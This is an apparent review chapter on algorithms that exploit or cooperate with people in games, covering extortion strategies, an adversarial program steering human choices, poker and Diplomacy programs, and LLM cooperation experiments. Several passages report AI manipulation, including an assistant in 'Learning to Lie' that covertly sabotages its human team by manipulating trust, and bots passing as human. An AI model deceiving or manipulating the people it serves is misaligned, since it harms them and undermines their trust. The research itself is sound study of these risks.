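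When an algorithm adjusts slowly, a person who has found a weakness can exploit it for longer. Reinforcement learning can keep repeating a move after it stops winning, and the copies of KataGo that people played didn't learn from their defeats, so the same strategy kept working. But people can exploit fast adjustment too. The best-reply program adjusted fully after every round, which let people control it almost immediately. It would have been harder to lead if it had accounted for why the person was producing so much, or for how its own response would affect their later choices.

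Narrow training probably explains the weakness in Go better than slow adjustment does. KataGo had played an enormous number of games, but against itself, so its opponent had the same strengths and blind spots. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because changing the network's design did not remove the weakness. They suggest training against a wider range of opponents, which should make such weaknesses rarer, but they did not test whether it would eliminate them.

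## Algorithms built to exploit people

Researchers have also built programs to win as much as possible from people. Some follow a formula that works against any opponent, and others learn from records of how people respond. The strongest poker programs need neither method, because their opponents reliably make costly mistakes.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that some simple strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force an opponent to accept an unfair share. Game theorists had generally assumed that this was impossible.

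Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Call a player's surplus whatever they earn above the 1 point from mutual defection. An extortionate strategy makes the program's surplus χ times the person's over a long game, where χ is the extortion factor. The program only has to remember the previous round and cooperate with the right probability after each of its four possible outcomes. Press and Dyson give these probabilities for χ = 3:

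| Previous round | Program's surplus | Person's surplus | Program's surplus minus 3 × person's | Chance that the program cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the program cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the person cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, which is why economists call these "zero-determinant" strategies, but counting how often the program switches moves gives the same result. The program switches from cooperation to defection with probability 4/26 after mutual cooperation, and 13/26 after a round in which only it cooperated. It switches back with probability 7/26 after a round in which only the person cooperated, and never after mutual defection. Over a long game, it must switch about equally often in each direction. So 4 times the number of rounds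 of mutual cooperation, plus 13 times the number in which only the program cooperated, roughly equals 7 times the number in which only the person did. The numbers 4, 13 and 7 are the values in the fourth column, so that column must average zero whatever the person does, which makes the program's surplus three times the person's.

Against someone who always cooperates, this program cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The person earns about 1.91 points a round and the program earns about 3.73. If the person always defects, the program eventually does too, and both earn 1 point a round. The person therefore does best by cooperating every time, even though the program gets most of the gain over mutual defection.

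A higher χ gives the program more but leaves the person less reason to cooperate. With χ = 10, full cooperation would earn the program 4.13 points and the person 1.31. With χ = 1, as in tit-for-tat, the two score equally. Remembering more of the game doesn't help the person, because for every strategy with a longer memory there is one with a shorter memory that gives the same scores against the program.

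Press and Dyson simulated ten opponents that adjusted their play in small steps to earn more, and all ten ended up giving an extortionate player its maximum score. A person who thinks about why the opponent plays this way might refuse to cooperate, hoping it will demand less. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game. With χ = 3, the person gets a quarter of the combined surplus, a share that many responders in that game reject. But refusing can only help if the opponent might change its strategy.

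### Two experiments with opposite results

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested extortion on 60 first-year biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against a program, without knowing how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they faced. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, gives the payoffs as 30 cents each if both players cooperated, 10 cents each if both defected, and 50 cents for the defector and nothing for the cooperator if only one defected.

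Two of the four programs were extortionate. The stronger one used χ = 3, as in the example above, but was twice as likely to switch moves. The other two were generous, meaning that when payoffs fell below the 30 cents from mutual cooperation, the program's fell further than the student's. Against all four, students would have earned the most by always cooperating.

| Program | Students | Program's average earnings per round |
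|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 16 | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs did. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous one.

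By resisting the strongly extortionate program, students earned about 13 cents a round instead of the 19 or so they would have earned by cooperating fully. Full cooperation would also have raised the program's earnings from 19 cents to about 37. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that students gave up money to punish unfairness. More than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

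Some students may have defected because they copied their opponent. Students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. The extortionate programs opened with defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a student who always copied the last move would soon have been stuck in mutual defection. The generous programs opened with cooperation, so the same student could have cooperated with them throughout. Hilbe and colleagues also point out that when a student cooperated less, the strongly extortionate program's payoff fell 2.6 times as much as the student's. But that ratio comes mainly from the program's formula, so it is weak evidence of what the student intended.

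Students might also have given in if they had played for longer or had known that their opponent was a machine. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) varied both with 256 students in China. It used the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs from the German experiment and the same payoffs, expressed in points. The researchers told some students that they would play a fixed computer program and told the others only that they would play a fixed opponent.

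| Rounds | Students knew it was a program | Program that earned more |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate |

Extortion therefore earned more points than generosity only when students both played for a long time and knew they faced a program. In that condition, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated about equally often with the extortionate program (68%) and the generous one (65%). Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. When students didn't know they faced a program, their cooperation with the extortionate one fell over the 500 rounds, so longer play was not enough by itself to make them cooperate more.

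On the same scale, the programs in Germany had earned 1.92 points from strong extortion and 2.37 from strong generosity. The generous program did about as well in both experiments, so nearly all of the difference between the experiments came from how students responded to extortion. Knowing that the opponent was a machine made them cooperate more with one that was exploiting them, whereas in most of the experiments described earlier, people cooperated less with a machine or about the same.

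Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine, and so are more willing to try cooperating after it has defected. People may also see no point in holding out against a fixed program, whereas a person might eventually relent. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the students learned both that their opponent was a computer and that its program was fixed. Researchers could test them by having some participants face a person who had committed to a fixed strategy, and others face a program that might change its strategy. The length of the game probably mattered because the program's moves were partly random, which made it hard for the students to learn that cooperating raised their payoffs.

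Resistance makes more sense against an opponent that adjusts its demands. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identify fixed strategies, including generous ones, that make extortion counterproductive. If a person played the strongly generous strategy from these experiments, the two players' formulas imply that an extortionate program would earn 2.5 points a round with χ = 3 and 2.6 with χ = 2, while the person would earn 1.5 and 1.8. Both would earn close to 3 as χ approached 1. A program that adjusted χ to maximise its own earnings would therefore end up splitting the gains equally, although the person would have to accept low earnings until it did. Chen and Fu's results are theoretical, and people might not keep to such a strategy for long enough.

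### A program trained on human choices

Extortion needs no information about how people behave, but Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to find and use regularities in people's choices. They trained a neural network on records of people doing a task until it could predict each person's next choice from their earlier ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against simulated people based on this network, because training against real people would have taken too long. They tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

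In the first task, people chose 100 times between two squares and earned a cent whenever the chosen square paid out. Before each choice, the adversary secretly set which squares would pay. It was designed to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to schedule exactly 25 payments for each square. The researchers trained it on records from 484 people and tested it on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% or so expected when both squares have equal payments.

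The adversary usually began by repeatedly rewarding the person for choosing the target square. Once the person favoured that square, the adversary put rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it. Some people tended to return to the target after the other square gave them no reward, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

This strategy depended on a model of people in particular. Another adversary, trained against a standard learning algorithm, got that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time but got the simulated people to choose it only 58% of the time.

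The second task tested attention. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common shape, but not for a rare one that appeared a tenth of the time. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and couldn't see how the person was doing. It placed more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but still spread them out enough that people didn't expect them. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

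These two tasks show that a program can steer people's choices or cause errors, but the program earned nothing in either. The third task was a trust game, in which the program could profit at the person's expense. In each of ten rounds, the person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send any number of them to the program. The program received three times the amount sent and returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of what it received.

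They trained two adversaries on records of 232 people who had played with a program that chose its repayments at random. One tried to maximise its own earnings and played 209 new people. The other tried to make both sides' earnings as equal as possible and played 155. proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* (2021), a magazine article on the research, reports approximate earnings:

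| Program's strategy | Program earned | Person earned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own earnings | 270 | 145 | 415 |
| Equalise earnings | 230 | 240 | 470 |
| Repay at random | 190 | 260 | 450 |

*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares these results with those of several language models and reports the selfish program's earnings as 273.

A person who sent nothing would have kept 200 units, so people who faced the selfish program lost more than a quarter of that guaranteed amount. Each unit they sent added two to the total, so they sent about 108 of their 200 units. The program returned only about 16% of the tripled amount, but people needed a third to break even.

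People kept sending money because the program made high repayments in the early rounds, particularly to those who had sent little. It then cut repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. The fair program also built trust early but later repaid enough for both sides to benefit.

Dezfouli and colleagues did not compare the selfish program with a person pursuing the same goal, so the experiment doesn't show that a machine is unusually good at exploiting people. The stakes were also low. On average, people ended up with about 55 cents less than if they had sent nothing, and they might have stopped sooner if the loss had been larger.

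The method also depends on people reacting to the adversary as they did to the random program in the training data. In all three tasks the adversary leads people into unfamiliar situations, where the predictions may be worse. In the first task, the simulated people chose the target 76% of the time and real people 70%. That drop was small, but Blonski and colleagues also trained their optimiser against a model of human play, and it earned less than the people it faced when the continuation probability was high.

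People also differ in how easily a program can steer them. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, used smaller neural networks to analyse adversarial versions of the two-option task and the attention task. It found that 36% of people resisted the manipulation, and that these people had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. It proposes fitting such a network to each user's choices and looking for unusual changes, which could reveal that a company was using rewards to steer its users. The same measurements could help a company choose whom to target.

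A program can exploit how people typically respond in conversation without learning anything about the individual. proto.life also describes Adversarial Taboo, a game in which an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, while the defender tries to guess the word without saying it by accident. The attacking program repeated Reddit comments that had prompted another user to say the word. It won 46% of its games against people and lost 10%, and the rest were draws after ten turns.

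Against a defending language model, the attacker won 29% of games and lost 2%. The article concludes that people were easier to manipulate than the model, but people also guessed the word more often. Excluding draws, people won about 18% of games and the model about 5%. People seem to have taken more risks, and it is unclear whether they were easier to manipulate.

### Why poker programs don't need to model their opponents

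In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares five others, which the dealer reveals in stages. Players bet between stages, and anyone who doesn't match a bet must fold, giving up any claim to the pot. A player can therefore win with the best hand or by betting enough to make everyone else fold. In the no-limit version, players can bet any number of their chips.

In January 2017, four leading professionals played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit poker over 20 days against Libratus, the program described in Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The chips were not real money, but the professionals shared a $200,000 prize fund based on their results. Libratus won by $1,766,250 in chips, or nearly $15 a hand, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

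Poker players measure win rates in multiples of the big blind, a forced bet that was $100 in this match. Libratus won 0.147 big blinds a hand on average, which is far too large to be luck over so many hands. It also finished ahead of each professional.

*Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes the three parts of the poker program of that name. The first worked out a strategy in advance for a simplified version of poker. The second calculated a more detailed strategy during each hand for the situation the players had reached. The third extended the original strategy in response to what opponents did, mainly by working out better replies to bet sizes that the simplified version had left out. These replies closed gaps in the program's own play, but the program was not designed to learn each professional's weaknesses.

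The poker program Libratus did not need to exploit its opponents, because two-player poker is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players take turns going first, a program that plays the equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever its opponent does. Libratus only approximated the equilibrium, but the professionals it played against could not find a large enough weakness to offset their own mistakes.

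In poker, unlike matching pennies, an equilibrium program can gain from a bad opponent, because many moves do worse than others against it. Suppose the pot holds $100 and the program bets another $100, which is a bluff one time in three. A person whose hand can beat only a bluff would win $200 a third of the time by calling and lose $100 otherwise. Calling therefore earns zero on average, the same as folding, so neither choice is a mistake. But someone who calls with a hand too weak to beat even a bluff loses $100, and someone who folds the best possible hand gives up $200. The program can profit from errors like these without any information about which opponents will make them.

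This approach wins less from some weak players than a program designed to exploit them would. If a person folded every hand that could beat only a bluff, an exploitative program would bluff more often, while an equilibrium program would keep bluffing at the same rate. But an opponent can mislead the exploitative program by folding for a while and then calling its bluffs, much as people did with the learning programs described earlier.

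With more than two players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing, because the other players' choices can combine to hurt that player. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, still beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. It developed its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself and did not adapt to particular opponents.

In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, who shared $50,000 according to how well they did. After a statistical adjustment for luck, it won an average of 0.048 big blinds a hand, about twice the standard error. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 0.032 big blinds a hand. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for Libratus because there were far fewer hands and the margins were smaller. Still,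 it shows that a program can beat experts at a game where playing an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee against losing.

### Diplomacy and the need to predict people

In the board game Diplomacy, a program also has to win people's help. Seven players control European powers and compete for territory. They negotiate in private before each turn, then all reveal their moves at the same time. Players usually need support from others to advance, but promises aren't binding.

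In 2022, researchers at Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a program that planned its moves. It played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was more than twice that of its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Only rankings were at stake. The other players did not know that one of them was a program, so the result doesn't show how they would have treated a player they knew to be one.

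Unlike the poker programs, Cicero relied on predictions of what people would do, based partly on records of human games. A program that learns Diplomacy only by playing against itself can develop strategies that work well with its copies but not with people. For example, an attack that relies on support a human ally would never give will fail, even if the plan is otherwise sound.

Cicero's designers trained it to send messages that matched the moves it was planning at the time, so it was not simply a machine for deceiving people. It could still change its plans later and break an agreement. The 40 games don't show how much of its success came from negotiation and how much from choosing good moves. They are better evidence that a program can compete with people in a game that mixes cooperation and conflict than that it can manipulate people.

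### Newer programs that can talk to people

More recent experiments combine prediction with conversation or teamwork. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant joined a team of people playing a trivia game and secretly tried to make them fail. It learned to predict how much its teammates would trust it and one another, then used these predictions to influence the group's decisions.

The researchers tested one model of trust based on earlier psychological research and another based on data, and the assistant could use either to harm the team. A later version of the paper, *Learning to Lie*, reports that the data-based model best predicted people's assessments of their teammates, but the psychological model did nearly as well. An attacker may therefore be able to manipulate a group without first collecting much data on how people behave in that task.

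In the trust game, people could see after every round how much the program had returned, and they could protect themselves by sending nothing. A member of a team, by contrast, may not know which teammate caused a wrong answer, particularly if the assistant is right often enough to keep the group's trust.

LLMs can also gain at people's expense without being trained to do so, as GPT-5 did in the property negotiations and LLM suppliers did when bargaining over wholesale prices. In those experiments, however, people could refuse any deal that left them worse off than no deal.

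The older experiments on extortion and trust used programs that could not send messages, so people had to judge them by their moves alone. An LLM could explain an unfair demand, promise to repay more next time or apologise for having repaid too little. This might make exploitation more effective, but people could also ask questions and compare the LLM's promises with its moves. An experiment could test this by repeating the ten-round trust game with an LLM instructed to maximise its own earnings and letting only some participants talk to it.

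## Algorithms built to win people's cooperation

An extortionate program takes a large share of the gains from whatever cooperation it gets. Other researchers have tried to increase cooperation by building programs that people find worth cooperating with.

Tit-for-tat is the simplest of these algorithms. March describes early prisoner's dilemma experiments, reviewed by Oskamp in 1971, in which people cooperated gradually more with programs that cooperated at higher fixed rates. People cooperated much more with programs that responded to their moves, as tit-for-tat does, than with fixed-rate programs, and more than they did with other people.

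The payoffs may explain this. The game from the opening section pays each player 90 points for mutual cooperation and 40 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 120 and the other gets 0. Against a program that cooperates 70% of the time regardless of the person's moves, a person averages 63 points a round by cooperating and 96 by defecting. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 90 a round, alternating between the two moves averages 60, and always defecting earns 40 after the first round.

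Even the possibility of meeting such a program can raise cooperation. If players care only about money and know how many rounds there will be, reasoning backward from the last round implies that they will never cooperate. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that this reasoning can fail if the opponent might be playing tit-for-tat.

Suppose a game lasts ten rounds, and the opponent either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. A player who opens with cooperation, then copies the opponent's moves and defects in the last round earns 930 points against tit-for-tat and 360 against the defector. A player who always defects earns 480 and 400. Opening with cooperation therefore gains 450 points against tit-for-tat and loses 40 against the defector, so it is worthwhile if the chance of meeting tit-for-tat is above about 8%. A selfish player also has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because this keeps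 the other player cooperating.

Andreoni and Miller tested this theory in 1993 by giving participants a known chance of playing a tit-for-tat program instead of a person. According to March, a higher chance made participants more optimistic about their opponent and more cooperative. Participants with a 50% chance of playing the program cooperated more than those in sessions without programs, whether partners in those sessions stayed the same or changed. Some of this increase may have been a response to the programs' actual moves, since many participants played against one.

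### A program that chooses among strategies

Tit-for-tat suits the prisoner's dilemma, but other games may call for different strategies, such as taking turns. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) simulated 25 algorithms playing one another in a wide range of two-player games. Versions of tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the whole set. Only S++ ranked near the top on all six of the study's measures in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds.

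S++ starts by working out several deals the two players could make. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects, both could cooperate every time and earn 3. They could also take turns defecting on each other and average 2.5, or one could accept a worse deal than the other. The program selects five deals and prepares two strategies for each. One plays its part in the deal, and the other also punishes a partner who breaks it.

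The program punishes a partner who breaks the deal until the partner has earned less than they would have by cooperating. A partner who defects while the program cooperates gets 5 points instead of 3. If the program then defects, the partner can earn at most 1 point a round. After one round of punishment, the partner has at most 6 points, the same as from two rounds of cooperation. After two rounds, the partner has at most 7 points, compared with 9 from three rounds of cooperation, and the program offers the deal again.

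Crandall and colleagues call these strategies "experts", and they add a few more, including one that learns how to respond from the partner's moves. To choose among them, S++ keeps an aspiration level, which is a running estimate of the payoff it can achieve. It considers only experts whose best possible payoff is at least that high, follows one of them for m rounds, and then updates the level:

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff over those m rounds

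The learning rate λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose that λᵐ is 0.9, the aspiration level is 3 and the partner keeps defecting, so the program earns only 1 point a round. The level falls to 2.8, then 2.62, then 2.46. Now that the level is below 2.5, the program can consider the deal in which the players take turns and average 2.5 points. The program therefore starts with high-paying deals and accepts less only after repeated low payoffs.

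This let S++ cooperate with copies of itself, but not reliably with people. In an experiment with four games of at least 50 rounds each, people and S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people did no better with each other.

### Adding messages

Crandall and colleagues then gave the program a way to exchange messages and called the new version S#. At the start of each round, each player could send messages from a fixed list. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and not binding.

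Each expert has rules for which messages to send. For example, a strategy that punishes first proposes a deal and threatens to punish any breach. It then praises a partner who keeps the deal, complains if the partner breaks it, and announces both the punishment and the forgiveness that follows. Because the messages come from the strategy the program is following, they usually describe what it will do next.

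S# also uses the partner's proposals. If a proposed deal could meet its aspiration level, it looks for an expert that would carry the deal out. A partner could exploit this by repeatedly proposing cooperation and then defecting, so the program gives less weight to proposals from partners who don't follow through. It may also stop sending messages when a partner keeps ignoring the program's proposals.

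In the final experiment, 66 volunteers played a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game with each other and with S#. They could not see on screen whether their partner was a person. Without messages, people cooperated infrequently both with each other and with S#. When players could send messages, the rate of mutual cooperation doubled in both kinds of pair. S# sent more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and people sent more praise, but participants rated the two kinds of partner about equally for intelligence, clarity and usefulness of communication.

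Pairs of S# programs did better still. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to two human habits. Many participants abandoned cooperation after it was established, which nearly always lowered their own earnings, and a sizeable share broke promises. The researchers estimate that without these habits, human pairs could have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of programs, assuming nothing else about their play changed.

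The ability to talk seems essential to S#'s success with people. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later article on the same algorithm, reports that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't send messages, although it cooperates much more readily with similar machines. In the 2018 experiment, people didn't know when their partner was a program, so the results don't show how well S# would do if they knew.

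### What a machine loses by identifying itself

In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this with S++, the version that sends no messages. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, half against a person and half against the program. Within each half, the researchers told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a program and told the others the opposite.

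| Actual partner | Label: human | Label: bot |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 170 participants | 180 participants |
| S++ | 160 participants | 188 participants |

On average, participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% with people. The difference developed over time, because cooperation between people declined while cooperation with the program stayed steady. Participants cooperated less when their partner was labeled a bot, whether or not it was one. Disclosing that the program was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, enough to remove its advantage over people.

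Labelling a partner as a bot rather than a human made no detectable difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second and third rounds, participants cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human that had made the same moves. The bot label may have changed how participants interpreted or responded to their partner's behaviour, not only their initial expectations.

The program's learning probably added to the loss. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and fell as people defected. It fell further when participants knew they were playing a bot, which made the program less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. The measured effect of disclosure therefore includes the program's response to people's defections as well as people's response to the label. A program that kept offering cooperation longer might lose less, though people might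 exploit it more.

### Whether machines should be allowed to pass as human

Participants who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so a bot could leave people better off by hiding that it is a bot. To try to avoid this deception, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better when they treat the bot as a human. These participants behaved much like those who knew about the bot but had not received the advice.

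Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that only the people who deal with machines can legitimately decide whether to accept such deception. But a machine can't ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree on a general policy beforehand. As a precedent, the researchers mention orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury can't judge musicians by their sex. They acknowledge that the screen makes hiring fairer as well as better, while hiding that a machine is a machine may conflict with respect for the person who is deceived.

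A general policy could also weaken the effect it was meant to protect, because everyone would know that any partner might be a machine. The evidence on this is mixed. In the study by Dvorak and colleagues, British participants treated a partner who might be ChatGPT much as they treated a known human, but the students in Bonn contributed less when others in their group might be using AI.

Another reply is that people may have resisted S++ because it was silent, and that an openly labelled machine could win cooperation by talking. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) offers some support, from an experiment run before LLM chatbots became widespread. About 60% to 80% of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether that partner was a human or a communicative AI.

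### Talking with GPT-5.2

The most detailed test of this reply is the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos. Each participant played seven repeated prisoner's dilemma games, in which every round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another. Mutual cooperation paid 30 points each, mutual defection paid 17 each, and a lone defector got 37 while the cooperator got nothing. Anwar and Georgalos told participants truthfully in the instructions whether their partner was another participant or an AI chatbot.

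One group of participants could not chat with GPT-5.2, a second chatted with it once before each supergame, and a third chatted with it before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round. The researchers estimated which strategy best described each group's choices.

| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat per supergame | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
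|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Rounds in which participants cooperated | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Cooperate until the first defection, then always defect | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

One conversation before the supergame raised cooperation by 35 points, and further conversations added almost nothing. GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated in the first round whether or not it could chat, so the increase came from the human participants.

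Chat may have worked mainly by letting people learn in advance that cooperating earns more. Against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns an expected 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 points in a supergame, while always defecting earns 37 + 17 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 105. People without chat had no way to know this beforehand, but some seem to have learned it with experience. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose in that group from 34% in the first three supergames to 52% in the last three. In the group that chatted once per supergame, it was already 79% in the first three.

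The model's messages gave participants the information they needed. In the conversations before a supergame, 98% of its contributions stated a rule for how it would play, most often tit-for-tat. Only 3% of the messages between people contained such a rule, and the typical message was two words long. People wrote more about payoffs when they chatted with GPT-5.2, perhaps because its long messages prompted them to.

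Anwar and Georgalos also compared players' conditional promises and threats with their later moves. In the group that chatted every round, players who had promised to cooperate if their partner did kept the promise 98% of the time, but players carried out only half of their threats to punish a defection. These figures cover both people and GPT-5.2, and the model made nearly all the conditional promises and threats. They are therefore better evidence that GPT-5.2 kept its promises and often let defections go unpunished than that people feel bound by what they promise a machine, which is how the researchers interpret the kept promises.

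### Whether the penalty disappears

With chat before every round, participants cooperated 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person (p = 0.051), but the difference shrank to 3 points in the last three supergames. So there was no sign that people cooperated less with the machine, and little evidence that they cooperated more.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 were students in Lancaster, while the group that chatted with people and the group that played GPT-5.2 without chat were students in Birmingham. People also had 40 seconds to chat with each other but 120 seconds to chat with the model, whose replies took time to arrive. A difference between universities is unlikely to explain the 35-point effect of chat, but it could hide a modest penalty.

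The result can also depend on which people the AI is compared with. An earlier version of the paper had no human pairs of its own, and instead compared play with GPT-5.2 to an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler in which people who chatted every round cooperated 90% of the time. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people cooperated with the AI without developing the trust they had in each other. The comparison reversed when they added their own human group. That group is the better benchmark, because Dvorak and Fehrler's game randomly changed a tenth of the players' moves.

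Participants may also have used different strategies with the two kinds of partner. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with people, and unconditional cooperation was the most common with GPT-5.2. The difference in tit-for-tat is statistically significant, but the difference in unconditional cooperation is not (p = 0.062). The two strategies also look identical until somebody defects, and only 16% of rounds in the group that chatted with GPT-5.2 every round came after a defection. Many of the apparent unconditional cooperators may therefore never have had a reason to retaliate.

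In a repeated game, a person who believes the machine's promise has a financial reason to cooperate. In a single game, defecting always pays more, so communication has to encourage cooperation in some other way. In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025), 192 people played once against a person or an LLM, and half of them could communicate first. Communication made cooperation 88% more likely with both kinds of partner, but people still cooperated less with LLMs than with humans. Across this experiment and a 30-round game with 100 other participants, the difference was about 10 to 15 percentage points.

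Communication therefore increased cooperation with the LLM, but people still cooperated less with it than with a human. The finding that communication helped equally with both partners is less certain, because each combination of partner and communication had only about 48 people. Niszczota and colleagues also found that people cooperated more with an LLM after they had played with a human, so the order in which people play with the two may affect the size of this difference.

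### A machine that also looks after itself

How an LLM is instructed to behave may matter as much as its ability to talk. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) gave LLMs three sets of instructions. A "cooperative" LLM was told to care about its partner and help, a "selfish" one to maximise its own payoff, and a "fair" one to value both sides' interests but put its own slightly first. The 1,152 participants exchanged messages with an LLM or a person and then played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Half of them knew whether their partner was an LLM or a person.

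Among those who knew, participants cooperated with the fair LLM about as often as with people. They cooperated less with both the selfish LLM and the cooperative one, even though the cooperative one almost always cooperated. They rated the cooperative LLM as trustworthy and likeable but less intelligent than a person, and they disagreed about whether others would return its cooperation or exploit it. This fits the earlier evidence that people take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate.

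All three LLMs almost always said they would cooperate, but the fair one sometimes didn't. Wang and colleagues found that cooperation was higher when an LLM occasionally broke its promises than when it never did. This correlation doesn't show that broken promises increase cooperation. In each game, participants chose before they could know whether the LLM had kept its promise, so the effect must have come from its messages or from what participants had learned in earlier games. The LLMs' instructions changed both their messages and their moves.

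Although overall cooperation rates were equal, participants agreed to cooperate with the fair LLM in 87.5% of interactions, significantly more often than they did with people, and they broke those agreements more often. With 144 participants in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference in overall cooperation.

These results suggest that a machine can win cooperation without hiding what it is, at least if it can talk. It is less clear whether it can win as much cooperation as a person. The best support comes from the repeated game, where GPT-5.2 stated a simple rule and mostly followed it, so cooperating was also profitable. In single games, one experiment found a gap between machines and people, and the other found no gap for one of three sets of instructions.

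### Sharing out a common resource

A program can also encourage people to cooperate with each other. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained one to manage a common pool in a game that resembles maintaining a fishery or an investment fund. The manager starts with 200 units and shares them among four players. Each player decides how much to return and keeps the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40% and goes back into the pool, which can't exceed 200. If the pool runs out, the game ends.

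Players can sustain the pool by returning about 71% of what they receive (1/1.4). If the manager gives out all 200 units, the players must return 143 in total and can keep the other 57 every round. But each player earns more in the short term by keeping everything and relying on the others to return units.

The researchers first considered simple rules for sharing out the pool. Suppose the four players returned 40, 40, 20 and 0 units, which then grew to a pool of 140:

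| Rule | Player who returned 40 | Player who returned 40 | Player who returned 20 | Player who returned 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Proportional to what each returned | 56 | 56 | 28 | 0 |
| Halfway between the two | 45.5 | 45.5 | 31.5 | 17.5 |

The equal rule rewards free riding because each unit a player returns becomes 1.4 units in the pool, but that player gets back only a quarter of that, or 0.35. The proportional rule removes this incentive, but a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, has nothing to return, and is permanently excluded.

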